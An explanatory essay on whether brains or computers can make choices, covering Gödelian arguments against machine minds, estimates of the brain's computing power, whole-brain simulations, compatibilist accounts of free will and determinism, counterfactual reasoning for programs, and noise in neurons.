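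Lucas answered that an inconsistent machine could derive any statement, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, whereas people treat their contradictions as mistakes and try to correct them. This shows that we don't draw every conclusion from our contradictions, but our most careful reasoning may still contain some, because a contradiction can stay hidden for a long time. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from principles that he took to be laws of logic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

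Lucas also suggested that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. Even if we must, the assumption may still be false.

Paul Benacerraf raised a different objection, that even a mathematician who knew she was consistent would need to know which system she was before she could construct its Gödel sentence. The system might be far too complicated for her to understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. But if a colleague works out the mathematician's Gödel sentence, that shows only that the colleague is not the same machine as she is. If they work it out together, the pair may be a larger machine, with a Gödel sentence that neither of them can find.

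C. H. Whiteley showed that a single sentence can create this kind of limit for a person: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. It would be odd to conclude that the rest of us have a different kind of mind from Lucas.

### Penrose's version

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to avoid the problem by reasoning from the supposition that he is a machine. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything he can establish by reasoning. He knows that his reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so he can conclude that F is sound. He can also conclude the same of F′, which is F together with the assumption that he is F. He then knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, although on this supposition F′ covers everything he can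 establish. This is a contradiction, and since F could have been any formal system, Penrose concludes that no formal system captures his reasoning.

This argument is cleverer than Lucas's, but it still assumes that Penrose knows his own reasoning to be sound. David Chalmers argued that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction. If he is right, we should attribute the contradiction to that assumption, not to the supposition that Penrose is a machine.

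Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but says that his argument concerns only what they regard as unassailably true and that they can correct everything else. The computer scientist Drew McDermott was not persuaded. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. If that proof did not count as unassailable, it is hard to say which proofs do, except those that are in fact correct.

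Penrose went on to propose that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. He suggested that these processes follow undiscovered physical laws that no computer could simulate. The Gödelian argument is the main reason to believe in such laws, so the proposal is much weaker without it. Panu Raatikainen lists many people who have found straightforward Gödelian arguments flawed, including Gödel and Turing themselves, Putnam, George Boolos and Solomon Feferman.

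Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would not have explained what makes people agents. The philosopher David Coder pointed out, in reply to Lucas, that many people can't follow Gödel's theorem. Lucas answered that these people aren't machines either, though this is less obvious. But McCarthy's driver is comparing two journeys, and she can do that without seeing the truth of a Gödel sentence.

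### Gödel's own either-or

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. He had in mind Diophantine problems, which concern whole-number solutions to equations such as x² + y² = z².

The argument concerns a mind with unlimited time and memory whose mathematical reasoning never goes wrong. If no machine can prove exactly what this mind proves, the first alternative holds. If some machine can, then that machine's Gödel sentence is true and the mind will never prove it, so the second holds. Koellner (2018) shows in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that this disjunction is provable in a formal system for reasoning about truth and provability.

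*The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions* (2020) argues that no purely mathematical result could refute the view that minds are machines, and criticises Gödel for calling his either-or claim a mathematical fact. The criticism has some force, because no known mind has unlimited time and never makes mistakes, and there may be no fact about what such a mind could prove.

Gödel favoured the first alternative. According to Wilfried Sieg, he claimed as early as 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians, and in 1972 he was still trying to argue that the mind surpasses them. But he had not derived this belief from his theorems. Anyone who thinks the mind is a machine can choose the second alternative and accept that some truths about numbers are forever beyond us, which would hardly be surprising.

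### Weights with endless digits

The brain might also gain computing power from signals that can vary continuously, whereas a digital computer works in discrete steps. In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag studied artificial neural networks whose units multiply each input by a number called a weight and add up the results. They proved that such networks can do exactly what Turing machines can do if all the weights are fractions, and more if the weights can be any real numbers, including those whose endless digits follow no rule.

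The extra power comes from the digits of the network's weights. Suppose one weight is a number between 0 and 1 with infinitely many binary digits, one for each program in a numbered list of all possible programs. Each digit is 1 if its program halts and 0 if it doesn't. To read the first digit, the network doubles the number and checks whether the result is at least 1. It then removes the whole-number part and doubles again to read the second digit. With enough doublings, it can find out whether any given program halts.

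Each doubling also doubles any error. If the weight is off by one part in a thousand, the error is as large as the signal after about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and every later digit is meaningless. Real synapses are far too unstable to store a hundred digits in their width. A synapse is less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide, so the brain would have to fix that width to within less than the Planck length, the scale at which physicists doubt that ordinary ideas of distance apply.

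In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that even a small amount of noise limits analogue networks of this kind to patterns that a device with a fixed number of states can recognise. Such a network would fail to match brackets that were nested deeply enough. Copeland and Shagrir raise the same doubt about a design that stores a Turing machine's whole tape in the exact position of a particle bouncing between mirrors, because the design needs practically infinite precision.

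The logician Martin Davis also objected that Siegelmann's network gives uncomputable answers only because someone has already put an uncomputable number into it. It is also hard to see how we could recognise such a network if we had one, because we could test it on only finitely many questions, and some ordinary program would always give the same answers to those questions.

David Boyer pointed out that a person says and does only finitely many things in a lifetime, so a program could in principle contain them all, although a table covering every possible life would be impossibly large. Lucas replied that the question is what a person could do, not what she happens to do. But a brain has limited space and noisy parts, so, like a laptop, it can reliably distinguish only finitely many states.

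### Neither digital nor analogue

In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), Gualtiero Piccinini and the neuroscientist Sonya Bahar argued that the brain computes in its own way, which is neither digital nor analogue. A digital computer, such as a laptop, works on strings of digits, such as 0s and 1s. An analogue computer works on quantities that vary smoothly, such as voltages. Neurons mostly signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that either occur or don't, which makes them look digital. But their effect on the receiving cell depends on how often the spikes arrive and when, and both can vary continuously. We also can't read a spike as a 1 and a gap as a 0, because the brain has no common clock to mark where one digit ends and the next begins.

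If Piccinini and Bahar are right, the brain is not literally a digital computer, and people who say it is have confused a model of the brain with the brain itself. But this doesn't give the brain more computing power, because a digital computer can represent the timing of a spike as precisely as is useful given the brain's noise. Piccinini and Bahar also describe neural computation as independent of its medium, meaning it depends on the pattern of the signals and not on what carries them. So another material could, in principle, carry out the same kind of computation.

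This kind of signalling also does not make something an agent. When a doctor taps someone's knee, spikes travel to the spinal cord and back, and the leg kicks without anything comparing the results of kicking and not kicking. The nerves in that reflex use the same kind of signal as the cortex when the driver decides how to get to work.

### How much computing does a brain do?

If brains have no special computing power, perhaps they just do far more computing than machines. Even a single neuron is complicated. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) measured this complexity by testing how large an artificial network must be to imitate a neuron. They used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, which is a large type of neuron, from a rat's cortex. They fed the model random patterns of input through more than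 a thousand synapses and recorded when it fired, then trained artificial networks to predict its firing millisecond by millisecond.

A good match took a network of five to eight layers. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, a seven-layer network scores the first higher about 99% of the time. This still leaves the timing imprecise, because firing is rare. For a cell that fires once a second, about ten of the 999 silent milliseconds would on average score higher than the one with the spike. A single hidden layer was enough when the researchers removed the model cell's NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the cell's voltage. Much of the complexity therefore comes from those receptors. However, the network imitated another simulation, not a living cell, and it did not imitate how a cell changes as an animal learns.

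In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) estimated the computing power needed to match the whole brain. One of his methods counts signals at synapses. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and 1 to 100 arithmetical operations to reproduce the effect of each spike. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. After comparing several methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

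Most of the uncertainty is about how much of a neuron's detail matters. The seven-layer network for one neuron performs millions of multiplications for every millisecond it simulates. A hundred billion such networks, roughly one for each neuron in a human brain, would need at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Much of that computation would be unnecessary if most of the detail in each neuron doesn't affect the rest of the brain, but nobody yet knows how much of it does.

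On Carlsmith's central estimate, computers are already fast enough to match the brain. A graphics processor that Nvidia released in 2022 can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. But using that speed to render a film or look up moves in a table would not make the processor more of an agent. Carlsmith warned that the right software might be very hard to create.

### Models of whole brains

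Neuroscientists have made more progress with small brains. In *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly. They took the wiring from electron microscope images of a real fly's brain. Each model neuron adds its inputs to a total that decays over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold.

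When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The model also predicted which neurons in between would set off that movement. The researchers tested these predictions on living flies by using light to switch particular neurons on or off, and the predictions were often right. The model also identified neurons involved in cleaning the antennae.

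That is impressive for a model that treats every neuron as electrically alike and gets most of its information from the wiring. But the model leaves out the direct electrical connections between neurons, the slower chemical signals that adjust whole circuits, and learning. It also leaves out hunger, so it responds to sugar the same way whether the fly is starving or has just eaten. A real fly changes its behavior according to its needs. Since counterfactual sensitivity includes sensitivity to goals, the model lacks something that matters a great deal to whether an animal is choosing.

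Work on mammals is at an earlier stage. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, and recordings from some 75,000 of its neurons. In November 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a simulated model of a mouse's whole cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the supercomputer Fugaku. They generated much of its wiring from general data about mouse brains, because nobody yet had a complete wiring diagram of any mammal's brain.

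Biologists published a complete wiring diagram of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986, but almost forty years later they still could not reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour from it. The diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Biologists have not fully measured these properties, and nobody has traced the gaps to a process that a computer could not carry out.

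### If every brain process is computable

Suppose no such process is ever found. A computer with enough speed, enough memory and the right program could then take the signals that the driver's brain receives from her eyes and ears and send her muscles the kinds of command that her brain would send. It might not match her for long, because, as Piccinini notes, tiny errors grow quickly in chaotic systems, and the brain may be one. But it would behave as someone very like her might.

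This would refute the claim that no computer could behave as a person does when she chooses, but it wouldn't show that the computer was an agent. The look-up program for noughts and crosses can play exactly the same game as a program that looks ahead, but it doesn't compare any outcomes. The computer might also copy the steps inside the driver's brain. It would then make the same comparisons, unless simulating a choice doesn't produce a real one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet.

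## How can a system whose output is already fixed make a choice?

A computer that copied every step in the driver's brain would have only one possible output, given its starting state and inputs. If determinism is true, the driver also has only one possible output. It seems natural to conclude that neither chooses anything, because a choice needs options and each has only one.

Several computer scientists have answered that choosing is a kind of computation, and that a computation can take place even if its result is fixed.

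### The fruit and the cliff

In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) asked his audience to imagine a simulated world. A program specifies how the world starts and how to calculate each moment from the one before, so everything that will happen there is fixed from the outset. An agent in this world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left. The agent assigns a positive value to the fruit and a negative value to the fall, so it moves right.

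For Drescher, choosing consists of selecting an action according to how desirable things would be if the agent took it. The agent never moves left, partly because of what it predicts would happen if it did. If the programmer swapped the fruit and the cliff, the agent would move left instead.

Someone may object that the agent isn't really choosing, because the outcome was fixed in advance. Drescher compares this to saying that a computer isn't really adding up a list of numbers because the total was fixed in advance. The sum of 17, 25 and 30 was always going to be 72, but the computer still has to add them.

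This comparison shows that a process can be real even if its result is fixed, but not that choosing is such a process. A critic can reply that choice requires more than one possible result and addition doesn't. So Drescher has refuted one bad argument, but the rest of his case depends on whether his definition matches what people mean by choosing.

Drescher also says that "inalterability does not imply futility". A fatalist in the same world would reason that nothing can change the future, so it wouldn't care which way it moved and would probably go over the cliff sooner or later. An action is futile if the result would be the same whether or not the agent took it. Moving one way rather than the other would be futile if there were a cliff on both sides, but here the result depends on which way the agent moves. The future of the simulated world is fixed, but the agent's comparison is one of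 the things that fix it. Drescher adds that anyone designing agents to achieve their goals would give them a choice process, and that natural selection in a large enough simulated world would tend to produce one too.

### McCarthy's greedy John

McCarthy expressed much the same idea in logic. His theory of "simple deterministic free will" divides a decision into two stages. The agent first lists the available actions and works out their consequences, and then picks the action whose consequences it prefers. He wrote the theory in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change situations. It has three main ingredients:

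- **Result(a, s)** is the situation that would follow if action a took place in situation s.
- **Prefers(actor, s1, s2)** means that the actor prefers situation s1 to situation s2.
- **Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)** equals a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and otherwise equals a2.

A further rule states that the actor does whatever Choose selects. McCarthy's example is a man called greedy John, who has two possible actions, A1 and A2, in a starting situation S0:

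1. Result(A1, S0) = S1. The first action would lead to situation S1.
2. Result(A2, S0) = S2. The other action would lead to situation S2.
3. Wealth(John, S1) = $2 million.
4. Wealth(John, S2) = $1 million.
5. For any two situations s and t, if Wealth(John, s) > Wealth(John, t), then Prefers(John, s, t). This is what makes John greedy.

John prefers S1 to S2 because $2 million is more than $1 million. S1 results from A1 and S2 from A2, so he prefers the result of A1. Choose(John, A1, A2, S0) therefore equals A1, and the rule about what actors do implies that John does A1. If S2 had been worth $3 million, the same steps would imply that he does A2.

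The statements about results specify where each action would lead but not which action John will take, so McCarthy calls this part of the theory nondeterministic. Adding John's preferences and the rule for choosing leaves only one action that he will take, which makes the mechanism as a whole deterministic. The mechanism still has to include a description of a world with open options, because John has to work out where A2 would lead in order to reject it.

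The situations that John compares are also only rough descriptions of the world. In S2 he has a million dollars, and the description leaves out nearly everything else. McCarthy thinks that part of building human-level AI is working out what kind of thing such a description should be.

Under this theory, a person exercises free will when she weighs the danger to her eyes before walking through some bushes, but not when she blinks because something flies at her eye. Practice often removes choice, because a skilled person responds at once to situations that a beginner has to think about.

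McCarthy's theory also doesn't fully account for human choice, because people sometimes care more about an action than its results. Someone may keep a promise simply because she made it, without comparing the results of keeping and breaking it. McCarthy wrote a more general version that included preferences between actions themselves, but he doubted it was needed because he couldn't see how to represent such preferences except through results. This limitation doesn't affect his main point, since preferences between actions could guide a deterministic mechanism equally well.

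### What a planner could do

Someone may accept all this and still feel that her options are open in a way that John's are not. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky tries to explain that feeling by looking at how a simple planning program works.

Suppose the program has to find a route from San Jose. Its map shows a road from San Jose to San Francisco, so it labels San Francisco "reachable". The map also shows a road from San Francisco to Berkeley, so it labels Berkeley "reachable" too. The program needs these labels to keep track of what it has found, even though the car hasn't moved and the program may choose a different route. It must also treat basic actions, such as taking a particular road, as available from the start, or it would have nothing to search through.

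Yudkowsky thinks that "I could go to Berkeley" expresses a label like this. It means that some series of actions would get me there if I took them. A planner that considers several actions has to work through options it will not take, and it doesn't know which one it will take until it has finished. He suggests that, from the inside, this search feels like having several real possibilities. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take it to mean that all but one of their options are labelled "impossible", which contradicts the feeling.

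On this reading, someone at the edge of a cliff can truthfully say that she could jump, even if it is physically impossible that she will, because she would jump if she wanted to. She just doesn't want to. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from the "could" of chance, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time," which does not mean that I could have one whenever I wanted.

Yudkowsky cites no experiments showing that the feeling of freedom comes from such a search, so this part of his account is a plausible guess. His analysis of the word "could" doesn't depend on it.

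McCarthy (2000) had already defined a sense of "can" that requires neither feelings nor search. He imagined several automata connected by signal lines. To find out what one of them can do, we disconnect it from its output line and send our own signals down the line. The automaton can bring about a result if some series of these signals would.

In McCarthy's example, three automata start in state 0. At each step, automaton 2 adds the signals it receives to its present state. Automaton 1 begins by sending a 2, so automaton 2 goes straight from 0 to 2, and because its state can never go down, it is never in state 1. If automaton 1 had sent a 1, automaton 2 would have been in state 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, but it won't. Automaton 3 can't, because the 2 from automaton 1 arrives whatever automaton 3 sends. Automata 1 and 3 therefore differ in what they can do, even though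 all three automata are deterministic.

The example shows only that, in McCarthy's sense of "can", a system may be able to do something even though it is determined not to do it. Automaton 1 does not compare outcomes, so nothing in the example makes a choice.

That sense also depends on where we disconnect the line. If we disconnect it at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over. If we disconnect it where the nerves meet the muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned to. McCarthy then imagines an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain. If we disconnect the line there, the man can't telephone the President on a private number that he doesn't know.

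McCarthy thinks each of these notions is useful for some purposes. He also notices that we could keep narrowing them until a person can do only what she actually does. He regards that last notion as superfluous, but critics of compatibilism think it is the one that matters.

### The consequence argument

The best-known argument that determinism rules out choice is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) sets out its original form, which relies on two rules. Rule alpha is that nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. Rule beta is that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the fact that q is true if p is, then nobody has a choice about q.

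Applied to the driver who takes her car to work, the argument runs as follows:

1. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before there were people, together with the laws of nature, entails that she takes the car today.
2. It is therefore a necessary truth that if the past was as it was, then if the laws are as they are, she takes the car.
3. By rule alpha, nobody has a choice about that necessary truth.
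4. Nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. By rule beta, nobody has a choice about whether she takes the car if the laws are as they are.
6. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. By rule beta again, nobody has a choice about whether she takes the car.

Van Inwagen's argument is better than the usual argument from determinism. Determinism makes it impossible for the driver to cycle given the actual past and laws of nature, but it doesn't follow that her cycling is impossible in itself. One reader of Drescher's talk complained that even Drescher goes too far in calling an agent's actions inalterable. Van Inwagen doesn't confuse the two kinds of impossibility, because he adds separate premises about the past and the laws.

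But his original rule beta is invalid, as Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996. Suppose I don't toss a coin but could have. Nobody has a choice about the fact that the coin doesn't land heads, because nobody can make it land heads. The same is true of tails. The two rules together imply that nobody has a choice about the fact that it lands neither way. But I did have a choice about that, because I could have tossed it.

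Van Inwagen responded by replacing "no choice about" with the more exact idea of untouchability. A truth is untouchable if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if she did it, the truth might have been false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because if I tossed it, it might land heads. Hausmann argues that rule beta is valid on this reading and follows from standard principles about counterfactuals. He leaves open whether the past and the laws are untouchable.

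A compatibilist should object to those premises. If determinism is true, then had the driver cycled, the past or the laws would have been at least slightly different. So if she was able to cycle, she was able to do something that would have required such a difference, and the premises can't all be true.

Drescher in effect rejects the premise about the past. He describes a property that the universe had a billion years ago if and only if its state then leads, under physical laws, to his right hand being up now. If he raises his hand, the universe had that property, and if he lowers his hand, it didn't. He says he has exactly as much choice about whether the universe had the property as he has about raising his hand, though he doesn't claim to cause or change anything in the past. This is less absurd than it sounds, because the property merely describes the past by what it leads to.

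The philosopher David Lewis (1981) preferred to give up the premise about the laws. He argued that if he had raised his hand, some law would have been broken shortly beforehand. But raising his hand, unlike throwing a stone faster than light, would not itself have broken a law, so he was not claiming any miraculous power.

Christian List has a different answer, which Birch (2020) explains and criticises in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*. List distinguishes a physical description of the world from a description in terms of people's attitudes and actions. Many physical states fit the description "she is deciding how to get to work", and some lead to her taking the car and others to her taking the bicycle. Physics may therefore be deterministic while both actions remain open at the level of agents. List thinks van Inwagen's argument confuses the two levels.

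Birch objects that List's definition of an open action refers only to the agent-level past, so it assumes what an incompatibilist denies. He adds the principle that an action is open to an agent only if it is physically possible at that time. With this principle and the premise that nobody can change how mental facts depend on physical ones, he rebuilds the consequence argument across both levels. List can reject the principle, but then he needs a reason to say the driver can do what is physically impossible at that time.

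Neither Drescher nor Lewis refutes van Inwagen. He can reply that it is not believable that anyone is able to do something that would require a different past or different laws. But he would then be assuming that the driver was not able to cycle, just as Drescher and Lewis assume that she was, so the dispute is about what it means to be able to do something.

### Would she have cycled if she had chosen to?

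The traditional compatibilist answer is that the driver was able to cycle if she would have cycled had she chosen to. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace this reading of "could have done otherwise" back to David Hume, and G. E. Moore developed it in 1912. *Dispositional Compatibilism* (Whittle 2010) explains that this reading seemed to make determinism harmless because we find out whether the driver was able to cycle by considering situations in which she chooses differently, so it doesn't matter that her actual choice was determined.

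The analysis has clear counterexamples. Schlosser's *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended* discusses Alan, who is so terrified of spiders that he can't even choose to pick one up. He is as strong and dexterous as anyone else, so he would pick one up if he chose to. The analysis therefore wrongly implies that he is able to. Betty is in a coma. She could choose to eat her breakfast only if she were awake, so she would eat it if she chose to. The analysis implies that she is able to eat it, but she isn't.

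Requiring that Alan also be able to choose to pick up the spider doesn't solve the problem if that means he would choose to if he chose to choose to. We would then have to ask whether he could make that earlier choice.

A computer can fail in the same way as Alan. Imagine a chess program with a bug that leaves every knight move off the list of moves to compare. The program would play a knight move if the comparison selected one, but the comparison never receives one. In contrast, the program would have played a bishop move that came second in the scoring if the position had made it score higher. The program is deterministic with or without the bug, but it can choose to move a knight only if the bug is absent.

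Some recent compatibilists say that an ability is a disposition. A glass is disposed to break when dropped, even if no one ever drops it, and determinism doesn't make it less fragile. Michael Fara proposed that to be able to do something is to be disposed to do it when one tries. Kadri Vihvelin added that the disposition must depend on some intrinsic property of the agent, such as a working nervous system.

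Vihvelin's addition deals with a case that Keith Lehrer devised. A device hidden in a man's brain paralyses him whenever he chooses not to act. He has chosen not to act, so he is paralysed. But if he had chosen to act, the device would have stayed off and he would have moved, so the traditional analysis counts him as able to move. On Vihvelin's view he has lost that ability, because the paralysis has removed the working connection between his brain and his muscles.

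Alan's case is harder to deal with. Fara says that Alan has no disposition to pick up spiders when he tries, because he could never try. Randolph Clarke replies that a rubber ball nailed to a wall can't drop either, but it is still rubbery and so still disposed to bounce when dropped. Vihvelin thinks that someone like Alan would fail if he were just brave enough to try but his phobia were otherwise intact. Schlosser wonders why someone brave enough to form an effective intention would not also be brave enough to act on it. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, conclude that the dispositional view shares some of the problems of the analysis it replaced.

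Schlosser's own account seems more promising. He says someone is able to do something if it is in her repertoire, she would do it if she intended to, and she is able to intend it. She is able to intend it if forming that intention is in her repertoire and she would form it in a range of similar situations in which she had reason to. The regress stops there because we only need to respond to our reasons, not choose them.

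Alan doesn't meet these conditions, because he can't form the intention. The driver does meet them. She knows how to cycle, she would cycle if she intended to, and she would intend to if she had no shopping to do. (The conditions are meant to be enough for an ability, not to define one. A good golfer may be able to sink an easy putt even though she tries and misses.)

*Are Abilities Dispositions?* explains that incompatibilists tend to reject both the conditional and the dispositional accounts of the ability to do otherwise. They point out that a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water, but whether it dissolves is not up to the cube. Schlosser replies that the driver, unlike a sugar cube, acts on intentions or reasons.

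This is a good account of how the driver differs from the sugar cube. It doesn't show that she could have cycled given exactly the same reasons, past and laws, which is what incompatibilists want. Schlosser accepts that the consequence argument against his view may end in an impasse. But he has shown that a deterministic world can contain a real difference between someone who is able to do otherwise and someone who isn't, and the traditional analysis got that difference wrong.

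### The ultimate source

Other critics care less about alternatives than about where a decision comes from. Programmers wrote the rules a computer uses to compare its options, and the driver's genes and upbringing shaped the rules she uses. The philosopher Robert Kane argued that to have free will, a person must be the ultimate source of her actions.

Derk Pereboom illustrated the problem with stories about manipulation. In one, neuroscientists secretly arrange a man's brain so that he reasons his way to committing a murder. Most people would say he is not to blame. Pereboom argues that ordinary causes that nobody intended would determine the man's reasoning just as completely, so they should excuse him too. The worry seems to apply especially well to computers, because somebody did arrange their reasoning.

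In *The Ultimate Source* (2008), Yudkowsky answers the demand by imagining someone who runs into a burning orphanage to rescue a toddler. She might not have done so if her parents hadn't taught her to help people, or if she hadn't read superhero comics as a child. But an event can have many causes, so her upbringing and her decision can both be causes of the rescue. The people who wrote the comics helped make her the kind of person who would go in, but they didn't decide that she would, because they never thought about this fire or weighed its dangers.

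The same is true of some programs. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The engineers who built it could not have beaten him themselves, so they can't have worked out its moves in advance. They designed the method for comparing moves, and the machine used it to choose its moves during the games.

Yudkowsky also argues that nobody could be the sole ultimate source of her actions, because she would have to create her own character without an earlier character to guide her. Even a time traveller who went back and built herself from atoms would rely on the personality she already had.

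That is convincing against the most extreme form of the demand, but Kane requires only that some of the earlier choices that formed a person's character were not determined. Schlosser reports Bernard Berofsky's reply that if chance plays a part in our decisions, we can still trace their causes into the distant past, but those causes make the decisions probable instead of certain. Indeterminism adds the possibility of doing otherwise, so Berofsky thinks the worry about ultimate sources is really the worry about alternatives.

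This works better against Kane than against Pereboom, who doesn't think free will requires alternatives. The man in Pereboom's story may also respond to reasons very well. If he would have spared his victim on learning that someone was watching, he has much of what Schlosser asks for, yet he still doesn't seem to be to blame.

But manipulation threatens responsibility more than it threatens choice. Suppose someone secretly implanted the driver's desire to go shopping. She still compares the car with the bicycle and takes the car because it will get her to the shop. She selects an action for its results, even though she can't take credit for wanting them.

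### If the program had output something else

All these accounts depend on statements about what would happen if the agent acted differently. For a known program, such statements raise a technical problem that ordinary counterfactuals do not.

Suppose that we know a program's complete text and its input, and that running it on this input gives the output "right". That result is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 17 and 25. Although a car could have come over the hill when none did, this program could not have output "left" while following its rules on this input. If we suppose that it did, we contradict the mathematical fact, and a contradiction implies every statement. We can then infer both that the agent would have fallen off the cliff and that it would have found more fruit.

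Drescher admits that his case requires a theory of what he calls the "would be-if" relation, and that he doesn't have one. Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl have both given formal accounts of counterfactuals, but Drescher isn't sure either is right for making choices.

In simple cases we can avoid the problem. A chess program doesn't reason about its own code when it tries out a move on its internal board. McCarthy and Pearl avoid the problem in a similar way, but by intervening from outside: McCarthy disconnects the output line, and Pearl sets one variable by hand and leaves its causes alone. We imagine that something overrides the program's output, which is possible, and don't have to imagine the program disobeying its own rules.

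This is not enough when another system runs the same program. Suppose two computers run the same program on the same inputs, and each must either cooperate or defect. In Drescher's version of this game, the prisoner's dilemma, each gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $100 and the other gets nothing.

If we override the output of one computer, the other's output stays the same. Defecting then earns a dollar more whatever the other does, so by the causal method both computers defect and get $1 each. But two copies of one program with the same input can't give different outputs. If one had cooperated, the other would have too, and each would have had $99. Drescher thinks this second way of reasoning is right. Defenders of the causal method reply that neither computer's output has any effect on the other's.

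One proposal that accounts for the copies is to change the output of the abstract program instead of the output of one machine. We suppose that the program answers "cooperate" wherever it runs. This leads to the $99, but it requires supposing that a mathematical fact is false, and nobody has a general rule for deciding which other mathematical facts would then be false too.

A more modest proposal is that there is no fact about what would have happened, only the agent's ignorance of what it is going to do. While it is still deciding, it can use ordinary "if … then" statements, which logicians count as true whenever the "if" part is false. The danger is that the agent will learn too much about itself. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10, and consider this statement:

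*If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.*

If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because the part about the $10 is automatically true when the agent doesn't take the $10. So the agent can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that the agent can then prove the statement, and so it may take the $5 for no good reason.

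One remedy is to have the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. As long as it proves only truths, it will never find such a proof, so it can't rule out an option before it has compared the results.

One could also say that if the agent had acted differently, it would have had a different program. This is consistent, but it means that the programmers would have written something else, so the past would have been different, as it would have been if Drescher had lowered his hand. It may also lead the agent to consider the wrong situations. Suppose it has learned over a hundred rounds that the left box holds $10 and the right box holds $5. A world in which its programmers made it go right anyway might differ in other ways, including how much the boxes hold, so what the agent would win there is a poor guide to what it should do in the actual world.

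None of these proposals has won general agreement. They are attempts to say how an agent should reason when it, or something that predicts it, has a complete description of its program. A person with a complete description of her own brain would face the same problem if brain processes are computable. The driver has no such description and doesn't need one to get to work. Like greedy John, she compares rough descriptions of two outcomes, and the one in which she takes the bicycle and comes home without food involves no contradiction.

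## Do randomness and unpredictability set the brain apart?

Drescher's fruit-seeker and McCarthy's greedy John are deterministic, as are most computers, but many people believe that brains are not. Wilson thought that oscillating neurons escape determinism. He added that engineers design computers to have no alternative actions, because a computer that might do something else would not work properly.

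He is right about the engineering. Heat makes the electrons in a chip move randomly, but a digital circuit treats every voltage in a low range as 0 and every voltage in a high range as 1, so this motion almost never changes a digit. If neurons lack this protection, chance may affect people's actions in a way that it doesn't affect an ordinary computer's, but it would still be unclear why that would make people better at choosing.

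### Noise in neurons

Most of the noise in the brain seems to come from the unreliable release of chemical signals at synapses, where Eccles thought the mind might act. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts the average chance that an impulse causes a release at 0.2 to 0.8, and experiments on living animals suggest the low end of that range. If ten impulses reach a cell at about the same time, typically two to eight of them cause a release, but the number could be anything from zero to ten.

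Ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, also open and close partly at random. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks them second to synapses as a source of noise, but they can still matter a good deal. In the experiments in *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, noise that ended before a signal arrived still disturbed the cell's channels. This disturbance accounted for about half the precision the cell lost when noise accompanied the signal.

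However, noise at each synapse need not make the whole cell erratic. Suppose that each impulse has a 20% chance of causing a release. Ten impulses will produce two releases on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is more than half the average. A thousand impulses will produce 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 13, or 6% of the average. This calculation assumes that synapses fail independently, and *Neural variability, or lack thereof* suggests that they largely do. When experimenters bypass the synapses by injecting a fluctuating current directly into a neuron, the neuron responds to the same current in the same way each time, to within about a millisecond, and deterministic models predict its responses well.

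A network of neurons can undo some of this averaging, because each cell's errors affect many others. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* describes a detailed simulation of a small piece of cortex, in which random release at synapses made activity diverge quickly from one run to the next. The same circuit could still fire at reliable times in response to an outside signal. The researchers claim only that the cortex can do this, not that it usually does.

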